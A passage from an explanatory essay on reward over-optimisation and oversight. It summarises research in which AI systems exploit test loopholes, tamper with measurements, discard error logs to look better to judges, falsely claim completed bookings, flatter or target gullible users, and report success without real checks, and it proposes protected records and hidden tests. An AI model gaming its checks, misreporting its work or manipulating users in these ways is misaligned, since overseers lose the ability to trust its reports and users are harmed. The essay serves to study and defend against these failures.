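On this curve, nobody could draw enough drafts to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. In the RL formula, the gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The coefficients are not comparable between the two formulas. For example, a = 1 and b = 0.2 would put the RL peak at d = 55. The distances are not comparable either, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement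 learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A safe limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although one might expect a more capable policy to exploit errors faster. Independent normal error would only slow the gain in the gold score, so it cannot explain why the score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data.

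The gold model is a simplification because it covers the mismatch between a reward model and its labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. The policies were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

Later evidence is stronger for the general shape than for either formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for the outcome. The RL formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

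Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the gain from optimisation. Aouad and colleagues propose that the largest possible gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation doesn't help, because the comparisons hold too little information about which outputs are best. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises this ceiling by only about 40%.

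In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons, M, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 drafts. With the smallest reward model and clean labels, √log M explained 99% of the variation in these peak scores, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Plain log M also explained 99%, and fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The evidence that peak scores grow slowly with more data is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with a policy in training.

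### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The curves describe particular reward models. Researchers have also studied formally what conditions a score must meet for optimisation to be safe in general. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the expected score and lower the expected outcome. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if, for each room, the robot either always cleans it or never does.

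The score is no longer safe if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic, every day, scores 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores 0.9 and is worth 1.9, so the worse policy gets the higher score. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the outcome does, or if either the proxy or the outcome is the same for every policy. Language models choose their words partly at random, so practically no useful proxy for them would be unhackable. But the definition is very strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if any bad change of policy exists, even one that training would never make.

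*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, explains how optimising a score can take resources away from things the score omits. Suppose an agent has ten hours to spend on a database's speed, tested functions, security and readability, and each adds the square root of its hours to the database's value. The agent starts with a plan that gives each one hour, which produces a value of 4 and leaves six hours spare. The score counts only speed and tested functions, so the agent divides the spare hours equally between them, and the value rises to 6. It can then raise the score further only by moving hours away from security and readability. Once it has moved them all, the value has fallen to about 4.5.

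Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation for a score settles down, every attribute the score omits ends at its lowest possible level. If that level is bad enough, the user is worse off than at the start. The theorem depends on attributes competing for limited resources, and Skalse and colleagues note that it assumes diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more practical standard, comparing the trained policy with a *reference policy*, such as typical human driving or a chatbot before RLHF. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the outcome across the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a worse outcome than the reference policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few automated cars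 share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when everybody drives normally. But automated cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, which keeps traffic on the motorway flowing freely while the cars behind them never reach their destinations.

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower limit on the change in outcome:

outcome gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

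Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how much more often the new policy reaches certain situations and takes certain actions there than the reference policy does. It is calculated by dividing the new policy's frequency for each combination of situation and action by the reference policy's, subtracting 1, and averaging over the new policy's behaviour. This penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. The limit leads to a training rule of maximising the score minus λ√χ², where λ is the score's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

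For best-of-n selection, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With a normally distributed score and the correlation of 0.71 from the first example, the formula guarantees an improvement for the best of 12 drafts but not for the best of 13. The outcome kept rising in that example because the errors were independent and normal. A correlation measured on ordinary drafts is not enough to establish that errors have these properties.

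The experiments compared penalties on χ² with the usual KL penalty on individual actions. The table shows true outcomes for three of the five environments, where higher is better. Traffic and blood glucose outcomes are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Blood glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Score alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Score with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
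| Score with χ² penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True outcome | −0.93 | −43.4 | not tried |

The penalty on actions failed for blood glucose because small changes accumulate. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in every action, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For the chatbot, which gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty differ only in the divergence they use, and their results were close. All these figures use the best penalty strength the researchers found for each method, and an overseer without outcome data could not find that strength.

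In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) work out the worst outcome that a given correlation allows and train the policy against it. They report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments. Where their guarantee exists, it is larger than the earlier method's, but it stops holding at the same divergence from the reference policy. Neither guarantee covers behaviour that the reference policy never shows, because a correlation measured under that policy contains no information about such behaviour.

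### Keeping optimisation within bounds

An overseer who trains on an imperfect score can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, but the right limit is hard to choose. The rule from Laidlaw and colleagues requires the correlation r, and the budget from Aouad and colleagues depends on how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. The overseer has to estimate both from outcome data. Divergence also measures only the amount of change, so a small change in the wrong direction can do serious harm even within a tight limit. In the reinforcement learning experiments of Gao and colleagues, a penalty on KL divergence improved the gold score no more than stopping sooner would have, although they suspect that this depends on the training settings.

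The overseer also needs outcome data to decide when to stop optimising, because the score keeps rising after the outcome has peaked. She can save the policy at intervals and have the engineer check a sample of outputs from each version. Finding the exact peak this way takes many labels: in the example curve, telling the best of 100 from the best of 1,400 would take about 1,500 labelled outputs from each, if outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Missing the peak by that much makes little difference to the outcome, so a smaller sample that can reveal a large drop is usually enough. But the drop may be sudden, and widely spaced checks could miss the start of it. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then collapsed. Once the overseer has picked a version, she needs new labels to estimate its quality, since the best of several noisy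 estimates is too high for the same reason as the best of several scores.

Combining several scores helps to the extent that their errors differ. In the first example, averaging the scores of four judges with independent errors would raise the expected outcome of the top-scoring of 100 drafts from 1.8 to 2.2. If half the variance of each judge's error is shared, four judges raise it only to 2.0, and adding more judges can't raise it above 2.05. Language models used as judges often agree with each other more than people do, so shared errors are likely. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation. According to the title of one of these studies, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

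The overseer can also refresh the score by collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a training run of distance d into k such rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round of reinforcement learning has lost its whole gain by d = 7.4, while four rounds over the same distance would end at 5.1. This estimate rests on two assumptions they did not test: that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Retraining also leaves the ordinary selection error in a unchanged, and new labels cannot correct a mistake that the labellers also make. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for a score repaired with feedback is at least as good as the reference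 policy.

### Misbehaviour beyond the score

A model that learns to exploit its tests may do poor work on the task and also start to behave badly elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on coding tasks whose tests had known loopholes. For example, a program could pass by exiting early with the code that signals success. The models learned about the loopholes from the prompt or from earlier training on synthetic documents that described them. Those that came to use the loopholes then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, including tests of whether a model would disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague.

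The experiment shows what can happen when a model knows about loopholes and training rewards their use, but not how often ordinary training has the same result. Outside researchers cannot repeat it exactly because they lack Anthropic's models and the details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models.

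When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to use them under most of the KL penalties tried. When the only information about the loopholes came from about 70,000 synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to exploit them and the two GPT-OSS models did not. Misaligned behaviour beyond the loopholes was inconsistent. In the four Olmo runs with documents, its average rate across the evaluations was between 6% and 13%. Most of this came from the test about framing a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. Most other rates were below 10%.

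The exploitation may not have caused all of this misaligned behaviour. In two of the four models, training on the documents alone increased misaligned behaviour before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its own model. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run without loopholes. Golechha and colleagues then tried telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a technique meant to stop the exploitation from leading to other misbehaviour. Runs with such prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour on two of the evaluations, although the differences were unclear. An overseer who finds that a policy has exploited its tests therefore has reason to check its behaviour on other tasks, even if its coding scores have recovered.

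## When the system can affect what the overseer sees

A policy can raise its score by producing work that the tests misjudge or, if it controls part of the evidence, by changing what the overseer sees. For example, an agent that installs software may be able to keep error messages out of the log that the overseer later reads. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a policy learns from RLHF under *partial observability*, where the policy sees the whole state of its environment but the overseer sees only part of it.

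### Training for how good the work looks

In their model, each run of the agent is a sequence of states, s. Its true value, G(s), is the sum of the rewards the judge would give those states if she could see them. She actually sees a sequence of observations, O(s), such as the lines of a log, and several different runs can produce the same log. She therefore forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that log o came from run s′, and values the log at the average of G under this belief. When she compares two logs, she usually prefers the one she values more:

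P(prefers o to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [value of o − value of o′]))

Here β describes how consistently she chooses. Given enough comparisons, a reward model can work out the differences in value from how often she prefers each log. But standard RLHF assumes that she saw the runs themselves, so it credits each run with the value she gave to its log:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all runs s′

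Training then maximises the average of G_obs, which is how good the runs look to the judge, instead of the average of G. The two averages would agree if she saw everything. They would also agree if she knew exactly which policy produced the runs and reasoned perfectly about it, but that is unrealistic.

The *overestimation error* of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Averaged over a policy's runs,

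apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher overestimation error and looks better. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error and is actually worse. Overjustification leaves the judge better informed, but the effort spent informing the judge can take away from the task itself. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

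They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that is optimal for RLHF but not for the judge's true goals must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The comparison is with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not choose. The result follows from the equation above, because the RLHF policy looks better but is worse, so either its overestimation error is higher or its underestimation error is lower. Neither definition requires the policy to intend to mislead anyone. The result also covers methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

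### Hidden errors and needless logs

In the paper's first example, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards. A successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one −5. The agent can also set the installation to discard error messages. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the judge dislikes concealment. Successes appear in the log either way. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either did not try to install it or hid a failure.

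Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the judge considers both explanations of a silent log equally likely. She therefore values a silent log at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible failure.

| Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and log errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and discard errors | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Do not install | 0 | −3.0 |

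RLHF therefore trains the agent to discard error messages. Discarding them produces an overestimation error of 1.5, compared with zero for the honest installation, so this is deceptive inflation. If the extra penalty for hiding a failure is r, discarding errors looks better as long as the judge puts the probability that silence conceals a failure below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here because r is 1.

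A more suspicious judge would solve this problem but could create another. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds. Trying is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so the agent should not try to install CUDA. But a judge who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values a silent log at −5.4. RLHF then trains the agent to attempt the installation and log its errors, because the judge rates this above doing nothing. This is overjustification, because the agent does harm to prove that it is hiding nothing. A more trusting judge would not help either. Discarding errors produces either a visible success or the same silence as doing nothing, so the judge always rates it above doing nothing.

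In the second example, the agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default settings log only errors, so here silence may mean success. A verbose setting also logs successes, but the judge would rather not read the long output, so success is worth 4 with that setting and 5 with the default. Failure is worth −1, and half of all attempts succeed. The best choice is therefore a default installation, which is worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for a verbose one. If the judge thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, she values silence at 0.5. The default installation then looks worth −0.25, and RLHF trains the agent to use verbose logging. If she puts the chance at 90%, she values silence at 4.5, and RLHF trains the agent to skip NumPy, since any attempt risks a visible error. RLHF favors verbose logging when her estimate is below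 30% and skipping NumPy when it is above 30%, so it never leads to the default installation.

These deliberately simple examples leave out the danger that an agent will lie to the judge. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so their agent cannot tell the judge that it installed CUDA when it didn't.

### Correcting for what the judge believes

If the trainers knew exactly what the judge believed, they could interpret her ratings as judgments of what she thought had happened, but they might still be unable to work out what she wants. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. From her choices, the trainers can therefore infer only the average value she places on the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks they are equally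 likely, her choices fit a value of 10 for each kind as well as they fit −90 for a success when the agent wasn't set to discard errors and 110 for a success when it was. An agent trained on the second pair of values would always discard errors.

Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity* and give a formula for it:

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

B turns the values of runs into the values the judge gives to observations, and Γ turns rewards for individual states into values for whole runs. A change to the runs' values is part of the ambiguity if some set of state rewards could produce it and it averages to zero for every observation under the judge's beliefs. The NumPy example has no ambiguity because rewards belong to individual states, so the runs the judge can identify with certainty determine the values of the two she cannot tell apart. When there is no ambiguity, small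 mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values. If some ambiguity remains, some of the values that fit her choices can lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on the four cases above, using a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four. RLHF that accounted for the judge's beliefs found the best policy in three, but in the first CUDA case it still chose a policy that discarded errors. The theory predicts ambiguity in the second CUDA case too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The reliable gains are therefore limited to the two NumPy cases, in a simulated world with a handful of states.

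Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a judge's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or has a security vulnerability, because real judges do not hold probabilities over every possible sequence of events. They assume that the judge multiplies the strength of each feature she believes is present by how much she likes it, and adds up the results. Suppose she gives 5 points for valid code and subtracts 10 for a vulnerability. She rates four samples, and one has a vulnerability, but she misses it and gives that sample 5 points. Since she sees no vulnerability in any of the four, her ratings would be the same if she liked vulnerabilities, and a reward inferred from those ratings could favour vulnerable code.

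Adding a fifth sample, with a vulnerability that she does notice, solves this problem. She rates it −5, and the difference between the two ratings shows how much she dislikes vulnerabilities. Anyone who knows that the other sample is also vulnerable can then correct its rating from 5 to −5. Feedback from judges who make mistakes can therefore still be useful, as long as they notice each important fault in at least one sample. But making the correction also requires knowing which faults each sample really has, and an overseer often doesn't know this. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model, which depends on being able to find out what such a model knows. Their proposal is preliminary, and they leave testing it to future work.

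### Does ordinary training make answers more convincing?

The theory describes what training rewards, but not how often real policies learn to exploit it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about QuALITY stories and another to write programs for APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. They used two reward models for the question answering, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program.

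| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work approved before RLHF | Wrong work approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so the judges relied more on tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of these tests.

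Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of standard training, but later work casts doubt on that. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model received only the opening of each story during RLHF. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. In their own run of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

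They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, used a newer model that could read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model had exploited the reward. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

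In a reply published in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Withholding the story is a reasonable way to study judges who lack evidence, but it doesn't show what happens when the reward model has the evidence it needs. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings, without human judges. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a tight limit on program length might have encouraged dense code, but they did not re-run the training. The programming result is therefore in less doubt, but it is still unconfirmed.

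### Training on users' approval

Chandna and colleagues consider ordinary users' approval a clearer source of incentives to mislead than paid annotators' approval. In an earlier study of user feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

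In one environment, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to rate the chatbot poorly if it mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot told users that it had made the booking, tried to talk them out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never used the tool. This behavior closely matches the partial observability model, except that the chatbot could also lie about what had happened.

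In another environment, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some rewarded encouragement and others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them. The usual random sample of conversations could easily miss this. A sample of 100 would include only two of these users on average, and there is a 13% chance that it would include none.

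Two attempted remedies had limited success. Mixing safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on safety evaluations, which could falsely reassure an overseer. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, and the susceptible ones were recognisable from their backgrounds because the researchers had asked for traits that suggested gullibility or dependence on the therapist. The results show that a system trained this way can learn to target such people, but they don't measure how many real users would reward it.

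A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o completed on 25 April 2025 made the chatbot noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

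The checks before release mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users and began withdrawing it three days later. The user trial partly relied on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding that reward's faults. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The model influenced how these users reacted to its answers even though they could see everything it wrote, and an overseer who protects only files and logs would miss this.

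### Listing what the system can alter

*Measurement tampering* means changing a measurement so that it indicates a good outcome that has not occurred. It goes further than choosing what to show, because it makes the record itself false. Lang and Forré cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which a language model altered a file to make it appear to a simulated evaluator that the model had completed a checklist. More labels of the same altered record would not reveal the change, so the overseer needs a separate source of evidence.

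She can start by listing each piece of evidence she uses to accept or reject the agent's work. For each one, she asks whether the agent can write, delete, delay or bury it, directly or through another program. She then looks for a record of the same event that the agent cannot write to. For the database agent and the booking assistant, the list might look like this.

| Evidence | How the agent could change it | Record outside its control |
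|---|---|---|
| Test results | Edit the tests or the program that runs them | Results of a clean copy of the tests on another machine |
| Error log | Discard errors or bury them in routine messages | Commands recorded under a separate account |
| Agent's report | Omit a failure or claim a success | The airline's booking records |
| Code shown to a reviewer | Make it hard to read or avoid only the faults reviewers look for | None |
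| User's rating | Flatter the user or discourage the request | Whether the user got the ticket, from the airline's records |

The overseer should test the last column, because permissions are easy to get wrong. An engineer can log in with the agent's permissions and try to change each protected record. Even if the engineer can't change a record, the agent may still be able to influence it indirectly. For example, the agent can't edit the airline's records, but it could make a booking for the wrong day, and a check that only confirms a booking exists would pass. Where there is no protected record, as with the code itself, the overseer needs another way to check the outcome, such as hidden tests.

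She should also decide in advance what a missing entry means. In the CUDA example, a separate program could record every command and then check whether CUDA works. The log would then show whether the installation succeeded, failed or was never tried, so the judge would not have to guess what a missing entry means, and the agent would gain nothing by discarding error messages. This is better than rewarding the agent for proving what it did, which can lead to needless logging.

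After each round of training, the overseer can compare the agent's log with the protected record. Suppose the agent logs 50 failures in 1,000 installations and the protected record shows 52. After more training, the agent logs 5 in 1,000 and the protected record shows 60. The agent now fails slightly more often but reports only one failure in twelve, so its log alone makes it look ten times more reliable.

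## Checking outcomes directly: hidden tests, expert review and delayed results

The database's owner has to check it directly to find out whether its 20,000 lines of code will do what she needs, because no protected record can show that. She can run tests that the agent has never seen, pay an expert to read the code, watch how the database performs in use, or run a randomised trial that compares work done with and without the agent. Each check measures the outcome more directly than the one before, but usually takes longer and costs more.

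### Hidden tests

A hidden test checks a requirement that the agent knows about, using a case that it has not seen. In SpecBench, the hidden suites average 93 tests per task and combine features that the visible tests cover one at a time. For every task, Zhao and colleagues also have a reference program that passes both suites, so a perfect score is possible. They measure

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

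In one attempt at the SQL database task, the agent wrote separate code for selecting, joining, grouping and filtering records. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. A query that joined employees to their departments and then grouped the results failed, because the grouping code could not find the columns that the join had added.

Larger programs tend to have larger gaps. The reference programs range from 1,500 to 110,000 lines. For each tenfold increase in length, Zhao and colleagues report that the gap rises by 28 points in their summary and 27 in their results. The 27-point figure is for the 90th percentile, the level that nine in ten runs stay below, so it describes bad cases rather than typical ones. At that rate, the 90th percentile rises by about 50 points from the shortest task to the longest. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000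 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

Length still predicts individual results poorly, since the line accounts for only 21% of the variation (R² = 0.21). Longer tasks also differ in kind, as an operating system kernel is harder to write than a parser, so the trend does not isolate the effect of length. Some test suites are also small, such as the one for the SQL database task, which has 11 hidden tests, so a single test changes the pass rate by 9 points.

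### Reward hacking or honest inability

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but an honest, less capable agent would leave a gap too. Their own inspection of the programs supports this objection, since deliberate exploits were rare and most failures came from features that did not work together or unusual cases that the program did not handle.

One of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the hidden suite unchanged. The gap should shrink if the agent can make the features work together but had no signal to do so, and remain if it lacks the ability. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed, apparently because the combinations were hard to implement. Inability therefore seems to explain much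 of the gap on some tasks.

A fall in the hidden score during optimisation is better evidence of reward hacking than a gap between the visible and hidden scores. The agent that produced the lookup-table "compiler" had earlier written a real compiler of 7,900 lines in the same search, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the search selected by visible score, it kept the lookup table and discarded the partly working compiler. Running the hidden tests on every saved version would reveal such losses.

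An appendix to the same paper describes an earlier study of agents that speed up code for graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, the agent made a component faster in isolation without speeding up the full training job that used it. This too has an innocent explanation, because speeding up one component does little if other parts take up most of the job's running time. Asking the agent after each score improvement to check itself for reward hacking reduced the rate of such cases from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a separate set of ten algorithm problems, the same request raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

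Hidden tests can have gaps, and developers may already know some of them. Zhao and colleagues also graded a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The developers had relied on a public suite of over 900 valid programs, which could not reveal this fault. About half of SpecBench's 299 hidden compiler tests come from that same suite, so 83.3% probably overstates the compiler's quality.

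*Multi-Step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes how to build hidden tests that are fair and hard to cheat. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each requiring an agent to extend its own code over 5 to 15 steps. The instructions and tests for each step come from the same outside source, such as the official specification of a programming language. The tests use only the program's external interface, so they do not penalise an unusual internal design. Many steps also include public checks that let the agent confirm it has understood the request.

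Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders before release. In one attack, a program stored its answers to repeated inputs and appeared to speed up an encryption function by a factor of 194, compared with 38 for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its attempts. An attempt counts only if every step succeeds, and tasks have about eight steps, so an agent with an independent 82% chance of passing each step would score about the same. Agents that failed had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

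### Expert review of finished work

Code can pass every test and still not be worth keeping. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. Nearly all the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written them.

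The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, but this time accepted only 68% of them. METR uses this rate as the baseline, dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the work that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

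The 68% is based on only 47 fixes, so it has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the average difference would be between about 16 and 30 points. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size depends heavily on how strict these maintainers were.

Some rejections were for style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Others were for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the reported problem, which the tests should have caught. The opposite error, where tests reject a valid fix, seems less common. When maintainers reviewed work on 27 issues where the models had failed the tests, they found this error on only one. That rate is far below the rate of unfair tests that OpenAI found in the same benchmark, but OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model had trouble solving.

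The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use. The study therefore shows how far a test score can overstate the readiness of a first draft. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

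Tests may overstate quality more when code changes are larger. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them. METR staff reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests and would have merged none without changes. The original human solutions to these tasks averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The two results are not directly comparable because the reviewers, models and projects differed.

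An overseer who pays for expert review can, as METR did, hide who wrote the work and mix in some work that she already knows to be good. Without the 47 human fixes, METR would have blamed the models for all the rejections, including those caused by the reviewers' strictness. The overseer can also use the experts' verdicts as the labelled sample for correcting a test pass rate.

### Results after use

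Several months of use would reveal faults in the database that the test suite didn't cover and the reviewer hadn't thought to look for. The owner still has to decide what to count, because activity is much easier to observe than benefit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and estimated how their output changed as they adopted successive generations of AI tools.

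| Measure | Change with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes), autocomplete only | +40% |
| Commits, with interactive agents too | +140% |
| Commits, with autonomous agents too | +180% |
| Projects, all three generations | +50% |
| Releases, all three generations | +30% |

In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no increase in total use. They attribute the difference to stages of the work that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. For example, in a standard production function with this elasticity and equal weights on the two kinds of effort, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 while human effort stays the same would raise output by 24%. No amount of AI effort could raise it by more than 26%.

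The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase may come from people who adopted them as they began a busy project. Demirer and colleagues compared adopters with matched developers to reduce this problem, but matching cannot remove differences that the data do not record. New apps may also need more time to attract users.

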